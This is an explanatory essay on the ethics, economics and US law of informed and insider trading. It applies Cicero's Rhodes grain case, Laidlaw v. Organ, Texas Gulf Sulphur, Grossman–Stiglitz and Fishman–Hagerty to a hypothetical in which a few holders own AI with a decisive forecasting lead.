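# Who should benefit when advanced AI far outpredicts everyone else

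## What informed trading is, and the situation in question

Informed trading is buying or selling based on information or analysis that the market price does not yet reflect. It includes both a fund manager who reads company accounts better than others do and an executive who buys shares the day before a merger becomes public. US law allows the fund manager's trade but usually punishes the executive's. People have long argued about where to draw the line and why. The argument takes a new form if a few companies, funds or governments come to own AI that forecasts prices, elections, harvests and wars far better than anyone else can, because someone then has to decide who should get the gains.

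The debate is older than stock markets. In the third book of *De Officiis* ("On Duties"), from 44 BC, Cicero imagines an honest merchant who brings grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine, when food prices are extremely high. On the voyage he saw other grain ships heading for Rhodes, so he knows that the price is about to fall, but the Rhodians don't. Cicero asks whether the merchant may keep quiet and sell at the current price.

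Cicero has two Stoic philosophers, Diogenes of Babylonia and his pupil Antipater, debate the case. Diogenes holds that a seller must declare whatever defects the law requires and must not lie, but may otherwise get the best price he can. His merchant charges no more than his competitors, so Diogenes asks who is wronged. Antipater answers that people are born into a fellowship in which each person's interest is also the community's, and that nobody who takes this seriously could hide from hungry people that relief is close. Diogenes replies that not telling is different from concealing. He is not telling the Rhodians about the nature of the gods either, and that would be worth more to them than knowing the price of wheat. When Antipater appeals to fellowship again, Diogenes asks whether this fellowship abolishes private property, because in that case people should give their goods away instead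 of selling them.

Cicero sides with Antipater. He grants that silence alone is not concealment, but says you conceal something when you try, for your own profit, to keep people from learning what it is in their interest to know. He thinks the merchant is doing this. A few pages earlier, though, he quotes with approval another Stoic, Chrysippus, who compared life to a foot race in which a runner should strain to win but may not trip a rival. Antipater and his opponent in effect disagree about whether the merchant's silence is fair competition or the equivalent of tripping someone.

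The case still works as a model because the Rhodians get good grain but lack a forecast. Cicero pairs it with the case of a man selling a house whose timbers he knows to be rotten, where the buyer gets worse goods than he thinks.

### How a market turns opinions into a price

The mechanism is easiest to see in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays one dollar and costs 30 cents. A trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance of happening expects to make 10 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. People who think the price is too high sell, which holds it down. The price settles where neither side wants to put in more money, and one can read it as a probability.

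The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs exists only in pieces, often contradictory, scattered among many people. Prices can combine these pieces. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, tested this on the exchange Kalshi, where people bet on the next day's high in American cities. The prices beat the most accurate single public forecast in six of seven cities, and across all seven the market's typical error after one hour of trading was about 10% smaller than that forecast's. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, reports a study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Events given a *p*% chance happened about *p*% of the time, but the study also found systematic errors in some important areas.

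That second result is weaker than it sounds, because prices can be right on average and still let someone who knows more make a large profit. A market that prices a hundred events at 30 cents each passes the test if thirty of them happen. Someone who knew in advance which thirty would happen could buy one contract on each of those, sell one on each of the other seventy, and make $42.

Share prices form in much the same way, but there is no fixed date on which everyone learns the answer. *Informed Trading and Its Regulation*, by the legal scholars Merritt Fox and Gabriel Rauterberg and the economist Lawrence Glosten, separates informed traders from uninformed traders, who buy and sell to save, to raise cash or to get rid of a risk. Some people also trade on "news" that is stale or irrelevant, and others make a living by betting against them.

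A dealer, nowadays usually a firm with very fast computers, acts as the middleman, offering to buy from anyone at one price and sell to anyone at a slightly higher one. The gap between the two prices is the bid-ask spread, and the dealer earns half of it, on average, on each trade with an uninformed trader. The dealer loses to an informed trader, who buys only when the dealer is asking too little and sells only when the dealer is bidding too much. Economists call this loss adverse selection. Because the market is anonymous, the dealer cannot turn informed traders away and has to widen the spread for everybody.

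Some invented figures show how this works in a model that Glosten and Paul Milgrom published in 1985. A share is worth either $90 or $110, with even odds. One order in five comes from someone who knows which, and the other four are purchases or sales at random. If the share is worth $110, then 60% of orders will be purchases; if it is worth $90, only 40% will be. So a purchase order raises the odds of $110 to 60%, and a dealer who has just sold a share has to value it at 0.6 × $110 + 0.4 × $90 = $102. Competition between dealers brings the asking price to exactly that, and by the same reasoning the bid is $98. Now let half of all orders come from people who know. The quotes become $105 and $95, and the spread has gone from $4 to $10. (In this example the spread is always $20 times the informed share of orders.)

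The same arithmetic shows how the news gets into the price. If one order in five is informed, a second purchase in a row raises the dealer's estimate from $102 to about $103.85, and the quotes climb towards $110 as long as informed traders keep buying. The dealer infers the news from the pattern of orders alone, while losing money on some of them.

Informed trading therefore improves price accuracy, meaning how closely the price matches what the asset turns out to be worth, but reduces liquidity, meaning how cheaply and quickly one can trade without moving the price. Accurate share prices, as Fox and colleagues explain, direct money towards more promising projects and expose managers who are wasting it. Liquidity lets people save and get their money back at little cost, and shed risks they no longer want. It also lets companies raise money more cheaply, because investors pay more for shares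 they can easily resell.

### Four sources of advantage

An informed trader can have got ahead of the price in quite different ways, and Fox and colleagues distinguish four.

- **Own analysis of public facts.** In their example an investor studies published material on making car fuel from switchgrass and concludes that it is more practical than people think. Shares in the leading car maker trade at about $60; he reckons them worth $70. He buys a million over a hundred trading days at an average of $65.05 and makes just under $5 million.
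- **Speed in reacting to news.** A company makes an announcement, and a trader with fast machines acts on it before the price has moved. The advantage lasts for moments.
- **Confidential information from the company concerned.** An executive knows that $100 million is missing from the treasury, or that approval of an important drug is about to come through.
- **Confidential information from elsewhere.** A lawyer learns that a client is planning a takeover of some other company. The prediction markets have their own examples. Akin Gump's *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets* describes the case of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier. Authorities charged him in April 2026 with trading contracts on the ouster of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, while holding secret information from his military service.

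Trading on one's own analysis has the best reputation of the four kinds of informed trading, and Fox and colleagues give two reasons why it deserves it. First, the switchgrass investor's conclusion did not exist until he produced it, so the prospect of profit encourages people to produce new knowledge. Second, his conclusion concerns things years away, so without him the price might have stayed wrong for a long time. Fast trading on announcements is equally legal, but Fox and colleagues find no benefit to offset the liquidity it removes, since the price would have reflected the news almost immediately anyway.

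Cicero's merchant falls between these. He gathered his information himself on his voyage, as an analyst might, but the people of Rhodes would have learned it as soon as the next ships docked. AI forecasts can also fall on either side. A model that predicts a bad harvest six months ahead resembles the switchgrass investor, while one that processes a central bank's statement half a second before other people's models has only an advantage in speed.

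### The present rule in the United States

Traders may legally profit from their own better analysis, but not from confidential information used in breach of a duty. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases* bars insider trading, which is buying or selling a security on important information that the public does not have, when doing so betrays a duty of trust to the company, its shareholders or whoever supplied the information. The lawyers Michael, Griswold and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* that this duty separates insider trading from a legitimate advantage. The Supreme Court has affirmed that people who merely meet in the market generally owe each other no such duty. According to Manabat (2026), in *Artificial Insider*, neither Congress nor the Securities and Exchange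 Commission has made any insider-trading rule specifically for AI. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates futures and prediction markets and applies a similar test. Its enforcement director said in March 2026, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), that traders in those markets may use even confidential information if they rightfully own it.

Trading on an AI forecast made from public data is therefore legal, however much better the forecast is than everyone else's. Analysts have always pieced together small facts into a picture that nobody else had, and Michael and colleagues see language models as an amplified version of this practice. The legal danger they describe comes from what goes into the model, for instance when a bank's confidential deal documents leak into a system that also picks trades. When they wrote in July 2026, no court had yet decided a case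 of insider trading by or through an AI model.

The forecast is confidential information that could move prices, but it belongs to whoever made it. The owner may trade on it, and so may a customer who has bought it with permission to trade. An employee who copies it and trades for himself betrays his employer and is an insider trader in the ordinary sense. The present rule therefore allows a forecasting advantage and also helps protect it from theft, treating the forecast much like property.

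### The scenario

Suppose a few firms, funds or governments, called *holders* here, own AI whose forecasts are much better than everyone else's. The *forecasting lead* is how much more accurate a holder's forecasts are than the best available to others, and for how long. The lead is large enough that outsiders cannot close it by hiring more or better analysts. The AI uses only public inputs, such as news, company filings, official statistics and satellite pictures that anyone can buy. The scenario excludes holders that also feed their models clients' secrets, because that would add an ordinary insider-trading problem to the new one.

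Someone who holds a forecast can trade on it, sell it, publish it, or use it privately, as a government would if it bought grain before a harvest it expected to fail. The order of these uses matters a good deal. The switchgrass investor publishes his research through a journalist, but only after he has finished buying.

No such holder is known to exist. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots in that season of an AI forecasting contest run by the platform Metaculus, but by a margin indistinguishable from chance. People do already trade on AI forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. This is one man's account of one run from a tiny stake, and it doesn't show what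 would happen to a fund that tried the same thing with a billion dollars.

The old arguments rest on the assumption that rivals could catch up by effort, so they can't simply be applied to the new case. Fox and colleagues observe that hardly anyone would forbid people to profit from superior analysis produced by hard work from public sources. Their own defence of such trading rests on competition. People and money flow into research until the profit from a little more of it only just covers the cost, so ordinary researchers earn an ordinary return and only rare talent earns more. The merchant at Rhodes was one importer among several, and another man with a ship could have made the same voyage. Chrysippus's race likewise requires runners who have some chance of winning.

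If nobody can catch up, a holder's profit may not attract rivals who would compete it away. It may instead drive off other analysts, whose work also helped set the price. Nor could the losing side close the gap by studying harder. The old arguments may still hold. If the lead lasts three months and covers a handful of markets, they probably hold almost entirely, since other traders can still profit from effort. A lead of ten years across most markets would weaken them more.

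People who think about the case tend towards one of three positions. The first, which follows Diogenes, is that whoever builds the better forecaster may trade on it and keep the gains, provided that nobody lies or breaks a confidence. The second, which follows Antipater, is that everyone should have access to the forecasts on the same terms and at the same time. The third, which neither Stoic considered, is that the holder may keep the forecasts and trade on them, but the gains should be shared through taxes, public ownership or direct payments.

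## The view that the better forecaster should keep the gains

People who hold this view think that a forecast belongs to whoever made it, and that its owner may profit from it as from any other property. Diogenes defended the merchant at Rhodes for much the same reason. The modern version comes mostly from American lawyers and economists writing between the 1960s and the 1980s. Some of them argued that company executives should be free to trade on their employers' secrets, which is harder to defend than an AI holder's trades.

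### What carries over from the defence of insider trading

The law professor Henry Manne argued for this freedom in his 1966 book, *Insider Trading and the Stock Market*. He restated the case in *Insider Trading and Property Rights in New Information* (Manne 1985), starting with who gets hurt. A woman might sell her shares to pay for a house the day before the company announces good news. If an executive who knew the news was buying that day, she would feel cheated. Manne answers that she would have sold that day whether or not the law let the executive buy. She would have been better off with the news, as she would have been with more money, but the executive's trade took neither from her.

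Manne also argues that insider trading always pushes the price in the right direction, because the price then reflects more valid information. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had complained that large corporations fail to reward entrepreneurs, and Manne sees profits from insider trading as a good way to pay them.

Dennis Carlton and Daniel Fischel developed the point about pay in *The Regulation of Insider Trading* (1983). By Manne's account, they treat early access to information as a form of compensation that a company and its managers can bargain over. A manager who is allowed to trade should accept a lower salary. Carlton and Fischel also observed that few companies had banned insider trading when they were free to choose, and took this as strong evidence that a ban harms shareholders.

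The arguments about pay do not help an outside forecaster. A holder doesn't work for the companies whose shares it trades, so there is no salary to reduce, and the shareholders have agreed to nothing. But the usual objections to insider trading fall away as well. A holder betrays no employer. Fox and colleagues object that executives who could trade on secrets would have a reason to prefer risky projects to profitable ones, whereas an outsider has no say over a company's projects. (A holder powerful enough to influence the events it bets on would be a different matter.)

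Manne's claims about harm and prices do carry over, though the claim about harm is incomplete. Manne finds that the seller's position is the same under two rules, but he leaves out the dealer. In the example of the stock worth either $90 or $110, the spread widened from $4 to $10 when informed traders placed half of the orders instead of a fifth. The woman selling her shares bears part of that cost even if the executive never trades with her. Manne is right that nobody can point to a particular victim, but the loss still exists, divided into small amounts among everyone who trades. As for prices, moving a price in the right direction is worth more the longer it would otherwise have stayed wrong.

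Two of Manne's other arguments apply unchanged to a holder. The first is that even if a ban on insider trading made the economy richer, one would still have to ask whether the gain was worth the lost freedom. The second is that a ban is hard to enforce, because someone who expects good news can profit by not selling shares she already owns. This affects the price exactly as a purchase would, but leaves no transaction for a regulator to punish. A fund with a superb forecasting model could gain in the same way.

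### Why some profit has to remain

Because research costs money, market prices can't stay perfectly accurate or wholly uninformed. Suppose a share price already reflected everything that anyone could learn about the company. An analyst who spent a month studying the company would learn nothing she could trade on, so she could not earn back her month's pay. She and every other analyst would stop. But once nobody studied the company, its share price would become less accurate, and the first person to start studying it again would make a good profit.

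In 1980 the economists Grossman and Stiglitz concluded in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that a market settles at an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where prices are wrong by just enough to pay people for correcting them.

The $90-or-$110 share shows where that point lies. When one order in five is informed, dealers ask $102, and a trader who knows that the share is worth $110 makes $8 by buying it. When half of all orders are informed, dealers ask $105 and she makes $5. Now let anybody find out the value at a cost of $5 for each share they trade. People will take up research as long as it earns more than that, and they will stop when half of all orders are informed. If the cost falls to 10 cents, they will stop only when 99% of orders are informed and dealers ask $109.90. (The spread is then $19.80, so it is hard to see why anyone uninformed would still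 be trading.)

Grossman and Stiglitz have a formula for the same pattern. Let *V*<sub>research</sub> be the uncertainty about a share's value, measured as a variance, that remains for someone who has paid for research. Let *V*<sub>price</sub> be the uncertainty that remains for someone who only watches the price. If *c* is the cost of the research and *a* measures how strongly traders dislike risk, people go on buying research until

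*V*<sub>price</sub> / *V*<sub>research</sub> = *e*<sup>2*ac*</sup>

When *ac* is 0.1, people who only watch the price face about 22% more uncertainty than the researchers do, and when it is 0.001, they face 0.2% more. As research gets cheaper, prices get more accurate and the profit from research shrinks.

This gives defenders of the forecaster a reason that doesn't depend on merit. If the law took away all the profit from forecasting, people would stop paying for forecasts, and everyone who relies on prices would be worse off, including those who wanted the forecasts for free. Krawiec (2001), in *Fairness, Efficiency, and Insider Trading*, traces the insider trading debate to a tension of this kind. People who think of information as limitless tend to want it shared, while those who think about how it gets produced tend to want property rights for the producers.

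### Effort, luck and the tobacco case

The legal scholar Anthony Kronman concluded that if the point of letting people profit from information is to get them to look for it, the law has less reason to protect someone who merely stumbled on it. The standard case for testing this conclusion is the Supreme Court's 1817 decision in *Laidlaw v. Organ*.

On the night of 18 February 1815, three men returned to New Orleans from the British fleet with the news that American and British negotiators had signed a peace treaty. Peace would end a naval blockade that had been holding down the price of tobacco. Early the next morning a merchant, Hector Organ, heard the news from the brother of one of the three, who stood to get a third of the profit from the purchase Organ then made. Soon after sunrise Organ called on Francis Girault, a partner in Laidlaw & Co. The two had been bargaining the evening before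 over 111 hogsheads of tobacco. Girault asked if there was any news that might raise the price. Organ kept quiet and bought the tobacco for $7,544.69. One of the three men published the news in a handbill at eight o'clock, and Girault's firm handed over the bill of sale between eight and nine. The price of tobacco rose by 30 to 50%. Organ sued, saying the firm had then taken the tobacco back by force.

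Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ had no duty to tell Girault what he knew. He added that neither side may say or do anything to deceive the other, and that the trial judge should have let the jury decide whether Organ had done so. The court therefore overturned the judgment Organ had won in the lower court and sent the case back for a new trial.

Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, defended the rule because it rewards people for deliberately producing valuable information. He argued that someone who came by information without looking for it should have to disclose it, since he would have had it anyway. An oil company that surveys a valley before buying land there may keep its results to itself, but a passenger who overhears the results on a train has a weaker claim to do so. Whether Organ is more like the company or the passenger is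 debatable. His lawyer credited him with "superior diligence", but Organ got his news mainly by getting up early and knowing the right family.

Kronman's test seems to favour the holder, because a system built to forecast produces information about as deliberately as anyone could. Marshall's opinion supports the holder less clearly. He said that it would be hard to set proper limits to a duty of disclosure where both sides have equal access to the "means of intelligence", and the summary printed above his opinion makes equal access a condition of the rule. The holder's raw material is public, so in one sense access is equal, but nobody else can get the model needed to interpret it. Organ's lawyer called the demand for equal knowledge "romantic", because two parties never know the same facts or draw the same inferences from them. On his view, a better inference is as legitimate an advantage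 as an earlier start. But outsiders in the AI scenario have no remedy comparable to getting up earlier, which any tobacco merchant in New Orleans could have done.

Barnett (1992), in *Rational Bargaining Theory and Contract*, thinks that Kronman draws the line in the wrong place. Even a person who learned something by pure luck passes it on by trading, because his purchases raise the price and everybody can see the price. If he had to tell his trading partner first, he would have no reason to trade, and the price would go on misleading people. Barnett presents this as a paradox: letting people conceal what they know is the best way to spread it. He admits that *Laidlaw* is an awkward example, since the news was about to come out anyway. (The philosopher Jules Coleman, borrowing a distinction from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, objects that some information mainly moves wealth from one person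 to another, so that protecting it may reward too much searching.)

### Desert and consent

Many people would say that the forecaster has earned the money, whatever the effect on prices. *Laidlaw* contains an old version of this claim, in a footnote translating the French jurist Robert Joseph Pothier on the merchant at Rhodes. Pothier reports that most writers on natural law rejected Cicero's verdict. They thought the merchant had earned his profit by his "diligence" in arriving before the others, and by risking the loss of his cargo on the way. They also thought he owed the Rhodians no charity, because they were short of grain but had plenty of money. Nobody, they said, had ever accused Joseph of injustice, though in the Book of Genesis he foresaw seven years of famine and bought up a fifth of Egypt's grain without warning the sellers.

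Joseph comes closest in this literature to a holder, because he was an official of a powerful government and had a seven-year forecast that nobody else could make. Pothier himself had doubts about such profits. He imagined a seller who knows that grain selling today for 100 livres a cask will certainly be worth 20 in two days. He thought this seller could not honestly regard the grain as a fair equivalent for the money. He limited his objection to cases where the fall is large, certain and very near.

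The merchant was paid partly for taking risk, but the holder of an AI that makes thousands of forecasts may take very little, even if each forecast is quite uncertain. Suppose the holder makes 10,000 separate one-dollar bets at even odds and wins 60% of them on average. It can expect to make $2,000, give or take about $100, so it has practically no chance of losing money. A defender can reply that investors took the real gamble earlier, when they paid for a system that might not have worked. *Mistake in Contract* likewise places the merit in deliberate search and investment. But on that reasoning, the people who built the system and put money at risk deserve the gains more than someone who buys the finished system and runs it.

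The argument from consent is that the other party agreed to the trade, so the forecaster did her no wrong. *Laidlaw* is a difficult case for this argument because Girault asked Organ whether he knew anything that would move the price, and Organ stayed silent. Barnett accepts that the silence misled Girault but denies that it was fraud, because Girault had no right to ask. If every commodity trader could demand an honest answer to that question, there would be no commodity trading. Every seller takes the risk that the buyer would have paid more, and if not knowing this were enough to cancel a sale, nearly all sales could be cancelled. For Barnett, fraud has to concern the thing being sold, as when a seller hides a defect in the goods.

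The distinction between facts about the thing being sold and outside news works well for tobacco, where facts about the leaf are easy to separate from news about the war. It works less well for shares, because a share is a claim on a company's future profits. A forecast that the company's main mine will flood is arguably about the share itself.

People who buy shares know and accept that some other traders are better informed, but they may have no idea that one of those traders is right about nearly everything. Their consent covers only the risk they had reason to expect. Anyone who argues that the holder of such an accurate AI should keep the gains therefore has reason to support making the existence of these systems public, even if their forecasts stay private.

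### Who pays when an analyst wins

Fox and colleagues trace who gains and loses when people trade on their own analysis, and conclude that such trading is hard to call unfair. In their example of a switchgrass investor, the dealers who sold to him lost as much as he gained, but dealers recover such losses by widening the spread between their buying and selling prices.

During his hundred days of buying, uninformed traders who happened to buy paid more than they otherwise would have, and those who happened to sell received more by the same amount. An ordinary investor is as likely to be on one side as the other, so over many trades in many shares the effects should roughly cancel.

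An investor pays the wider spread whenever she buys a share and later sells it, so this cost does not cancel in the same way. Fox and colleagues argue that she is compensated in advance, because investors who expect to pay a wide spread later will pay less for a company's shares when the company first sells them to the public. Founders and early backers therefore bear the cost, since they receive less for their shares, but they also benefit because accurate prices make it cheaper to raise money. Fox and colleagues find the high pay of gifted analysts no more unfair than high pay for rare talent in any other business.

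The argument assumes that people are right, on average, about how much informed trading to expect. If a holder appeared suddenly, they would have expected too little. Suppose the holder's arrival widens the spread on a share by 10 cents, and the share changes hands once a year. The share's successive owners will lose an extra 10 cents a year in total, forever, which at an interest rate of 5% is worth $2 today. The price should fall by about $2, and whoever owns the share that day bears the loss. People who buy later break even, because the lower price makes up for the wider spread. So any unfairness is a single loss to existing owners, and later buyers would have no more complaint about AI trading than about any other cost they knew of when they bought.

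Traders in futures and prediction markets are not compensated for the wider spread in this way, because no founder sold the contracts at a discount. A farmer who sells wheat futures to protect himself against a fall in price pays the wider spread himself.

### How much profit an AI forecaster needs

Grossman and Stiglitz showed that some profit must remain for those who gather information. In their model, the amount depends on the cost of gathering it, and once an AI system exists, one more forecast may cost almost nothing. Suppose the system's holder places one in five orders in the share worth either $90 or $110, and each forecast costs it 10 cents per share traded. It makes $8 a share, as any informed trader would at those prices, which is $7.90 more than it needs to make the forecast worthwhile. In an ordinary market, that surplus would attract other researchers until it disappeared,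 but here it remains because nobody else can make the forecast at any price.

One reply is that the 10 cents leaves out the cost of building the system. Drug companies make the same point about pills that cost pennies to manufacture. If holders could charge only what the next forecast costs to run, nobody would have built the system. That is right, so what holders earn has to cover building the system as well as running it. It also raises the question of when they have recovered the cost of building it.

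Suppose a holder spends $10 billion on a system that then earns $4 billion a year from trading, and its investors want a return of 10% a year. If the lead lasts three years, they get roughly that return. If it lasts ten years, the profits are worth about $24.6 billion at the outset, so around $14.6 billion is rent, meaning income beyond what it took to get the system built. But if only one such project in three succeeds, investors need the winner's profits to be worth $30 billion to cover the two failures, and even ten years of profits would fall short. Looking only at the winner therefore tends to make compensation for risk look like rent.

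The leader may also have to keep building new systems to stay ahead of rivals who are a year behind and spending heavily, using this year's profit to pay for next year's model. Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning then applies to whole systems as well as single forecasts. Large profits draw more money into building rival systems until the profits only just cover the cost. The incentive argument fails only to the extent that rivals can't catch up however much they spend.

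The purpose of the system also matters, so two holders with identical forecasts could have quite different claims to the profit. A fund that built a model solely to forecast has to recover all its costs from its forecasts. An AI company that built a general model to write software and answer customers' questions may already have recovered its costs from selling those services, so its trading profit would have to cover only the extra expense of trading. By Kronman's test, the company's forecasts begin to look like casually acquired information, because it would have been able to make them anyway.

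A defender might still object that nobody can work out these sums in advance, and that builders who expect to lose the surplus after a success will be slower to start. That is a good argument against taking the money by surprise, but it has less force against a limit known beforehand, since investors can allow for it, as inventors do when they apply for a patent that will expire after twenty years. None of this affects Manne's argument from liberty, under which the holder would keep the profit even if all of it were rent.

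## The view that everyone should have equal access to the forecasts

On this view, nobody should profit from a forecast that the other side could not have gotten. Antipater wanted the merchant to tell the Rhodians about the ships, but the modern version is usually less demanding. Under it, a seller has a complaint only if they had no way of finding out the news. American law came close to adopting this principle in the 1960s, before the Supreme Court rejected it.

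### Equal access in US law

The principle entered securities law through *In the Matter of Cady, Roberts & Co* (1961), a case decided by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets. On the morning of 25 November 1959, the directors of the engine maker Curtiss-Wright cut its quarterly dividend from 62.5 to 37.5 cents a share. One director also worked for a brokerage firm. During a break he phoned its office and left word of the cut for a partner, Robert Gintel, who immediately placed orders to sell 7,000 shares. Those shares sold by 11:18 for a little over $40 each. The Dow Jones wire carried the news at 11:48, and the stock closed just below $35.

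The SEC suspended Gintel from the New York Stock Exchange for 20 days on two grounds. He had access, through a relationship, to information meant only for the company's use, and it was inherently unfair for him to exploit that information when he knew that the people he was dealing with could not get it. The SEC contrasted his knowledge with the results of "perceptive analysis of generally known facts".

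The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, widened the principle in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1968). In November 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a hole near Timmins, Ontario, and found copper and zinc along about 600 feet of it. The company kept this quiet while it bought the surrounding land, and drilled a barren hole nearby as a decoy. Meanwhile, several of its officers and employees, and people they had allegedly tipped off, increased their holdings from 1,135 shares to 8,235, plus options on 12,300 more. The share price rose from about $17 when drilling began to $58 the following May.

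The court held that investors may expect "relatively equal access to material information", so insiders must either publish what they know or stay out of the market. But it didn't require them to share their "educated guesses or predictions". They had to disclose only the basic facts, and outsiders could then apply their own judgement. It counted the chance that someone else has better judgement, or more capital, among the ordinary risks of investing. (The court also had no objection to hiding the find from the landowners, which it called a legitimate corporate aim.)

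Even at its broadest, the American doctrine would have let a holder trade on forecasts made from public facts. The court's reasons are less favourable to the holder. It objected that only the insiders could judge how likely a big strike was and invest safely, and a holder would be in much the same position. In 1968 it was easier to treat unequal judgement as an ordinary risk, because no outside analyst's opinion was as reliable as the evidence from a drill core.

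According to the SEC Historical Society's *Fair To All People*, *Texas Gulf Sulphur* remained the leading rule on insider trading for the next decade, until the case of Vincent Chiarella. Chiarella, who worked for a financial printer, learned from clients' documents which companies they planned to take over, and bought shares in the targets. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction on a theory of equal access to information. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), holding that Chiarella owed no duty to the people who sold him the shares and refusing to create a general duty among all traders. Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the opinion, also thought that so broad a rule would make markets less efficient, according to the same history.

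Three years later, in *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court went further and described as "erroneous" the theory that the law requires equal information among all traders. Raymond Dirks, a stock analyst, had heard from a former officer of the insurer Equity Funding that its assets were vastly overstated. He investigated, urged the *Wall Street Journal* to publish the story, and told his clients, some of whom sold their holdings before the fraud came out. The SEC censured him, but the Court cleared him. It said that a duty to disclose comes from a relationship between people, not from someone's ability to get information because of his position in the market.

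Both decisions interpret an existing law against fraud, and they leave open whether a legislature should require equal access. The SEC later required it for companies' own announcements, with a rule called Regulation FD.

### Advantages that nobody can lawfully overcome

In 1979 the law professor Victor Brudney proposed a test that, in Krawiec's summary, would prohibit trading on an informational advantage that others cannot lawfully erode. Texas Gulf's insiders fail this test because no outsider could lawfully have examined the drill core. The switchgrass investor passes, despite knowing more than other traders, because anyone could have read the same papers. Justice Harry Blackmun took a similar position in his *Chiarella* dissent, accepting advantages that people win honestly by "diligence or acumen".

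A forecasting model that anyone can rent passes Brudney's test, at least if people can afford the fee. A fee of $1 million a year would shut out nearly every individual saver, but a fund with a million savers could pay it for a dollar each. A harder problem is that the owner might rent out one version while trading on a better one, or run the model on the morning's news before its customers can. The relevant advantage is then the difference between what the owner uses and what it rents out.

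If only the maker can use the model, whether it may trade on the forecasts depends on what "cannot lawfully" means. On a strict reading it may, because no law stops rivals from eroding its advantage by building models of their own. But the scenario supposes that no rival would succeed, and on a looser reading, an advantage that nobody can overcome in practice is as objectionable as one that the law protects. The strict reading seems closer to the cases that inspired the test, in which the law itself kept outsiders away from the facts. Under that reading, the verdict would change if a government licensed only a few firms to build such models, because the law would then keep the others out.

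If the maker supplies the model to a few chosen customers, more people have the forecasts, but those customers have a weaker claim to them than the maker does. They didn't build or discover anything, and they have the forecasts because someone gave them access, much as Gintel had the news of the dividend. A trader whom the maker has turned away can't gain access by working harder. The maker's reason for turning him away matters. It might restrict a powerful model to vetted users because it fears misuse, which would be a reason to let those users run the model but not necessarily to let them trade on its forecasts. If the maker is selling exclusivity itself, its customers are paying for other people not to have the forecasts.

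### Rules chosen without knowing one's side

The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele argued for equal access in 1993 on the basis of "contractarian ethics", as Krawiec records. Arguments of this kind support the rules that people would agree to if they didn't know how they would fare under them. In this case, they wouldn't know whether they would own the forecasting AI or trade against it. Because the agreement is hypothetical, it doesn't depend on what real traders know about the AI's owner.

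Suppose a thousand people must vote on a rule under which one of them, nobody knows who, will become the holder and win $1,000 a year from each of the others. The average gain is zero, but each person has a 99.9% chance of losing $1,000 a year and a 0.1% chance of winning $999,000 a year, so anyone who dislikes risk will vote against the rule. People reasoning the same way might still accept the ordinary advantages that analysts have. The holder would win every time, whereas with ordinary analysts most people could expect to be on the better-informed side some of the time, if only through a pension fund that employs good ones.

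The result changes if the forecasts are useful to people who don't trade on them. If more accurate prices were worth $1,200 a year to everyone, even the losers would be $200 better off overall, so they would rather let the holder trade on the forecasts than have no forecasts at all. They would prefer a rule that gave them the forecasts without the loss, as long as somebody still had a reason to make them. They would be about equally happy with a rule that let the holder trade and then divided up its winnings. The argument is therefore a reason not to leave the gains with the holder, but it isn't a reason to share the forecasts rather than the money.

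### How one strong forecaster can make prices less accurate

The arguments for equal access so far have been about fairness, but Fishman and Hagerty (1992) give an economic one in *Insider Trading and the Efficiency of Stock Prices*. They show that letting a better-informed trader into a market can make prices less accurate, even though the traders collectively know more. They wrote about company insiders, but the mathematics doesn't depend on where the better information comes from, so "insider" can be read as "holder" below.

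Analysts decide whether to pay a fixed cost for a study that gives them a rough estimate of what a share is worth. The holder gets a better estimate for free. Everyone then submits orders, including uninformed traders, who trade at random. A dealer sees only the total and sets the price at the best estimate of the share's value given that total. Each informed trader knows that a large order will move the price against her, so she trades less than she would if the price were fixed. As in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, analysts keep entering until the expected profit from research just covers its cost.

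When the holder arrives, an analyst's expected profit falls and some analysts leave. Fishman and Hagerty show that if just enough of them left to keep the price as accurate as before, each share an analyst bought would move the price more than it did before the holder came. The remaining analysts could not cover their costs, so more of them would leave, and the price would end up less accurate.

Some numbers show how large the effect is. In this model each informed trader adds a certain amount to the accuracy of the price. Let *q* be how precise the trader's estimate is compared with what everyone knew beforehand, where precision means one divided by the variance. Then

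share of the original uncertainty that remains = 1 / (1 + the sum of *q*/(2 + *q*) over all informed traders)

An analyst whose study is as informative as everything known before has *q* = 1 and adds one third to the sum. A holder who knows the exact value adds 1, the most anyone can add. The table applies the model to three invented shares. The first column gives the number of analysts, and the cost of a study in each row is set so that they just break even.

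| Analysts before the holder arrives | Uncertainty left in the price | Analysts after the holder arrives | Uncertainty left in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 43% | 0 | 50% |
| 12 | 20% | 8 | 21% |

The holder makes the price of a share more accurate when hardly anyone was studying it. When four analysts were studying it, the price becomes noticeably less accurate because all of them leave. When there were twelve, the price becomes very slightly less accurate, which is remarkable given that a trader with perfect knowledge has joined the market.

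A lone holder who knows the exact value leaves half the uncertainty in place, because buying enough to push the price all the way to the true value would wipe out its own profit. While some analysts remain, a more accurate holder makes the price less accurate by driving more of them out, and only after they have all gone does greater accuracy improve the price. Fishman and Hagerty also show that a given total amount of information makes the price most accurate when the traders hold equal shares of it, which is the simplest economic argument for equal access.

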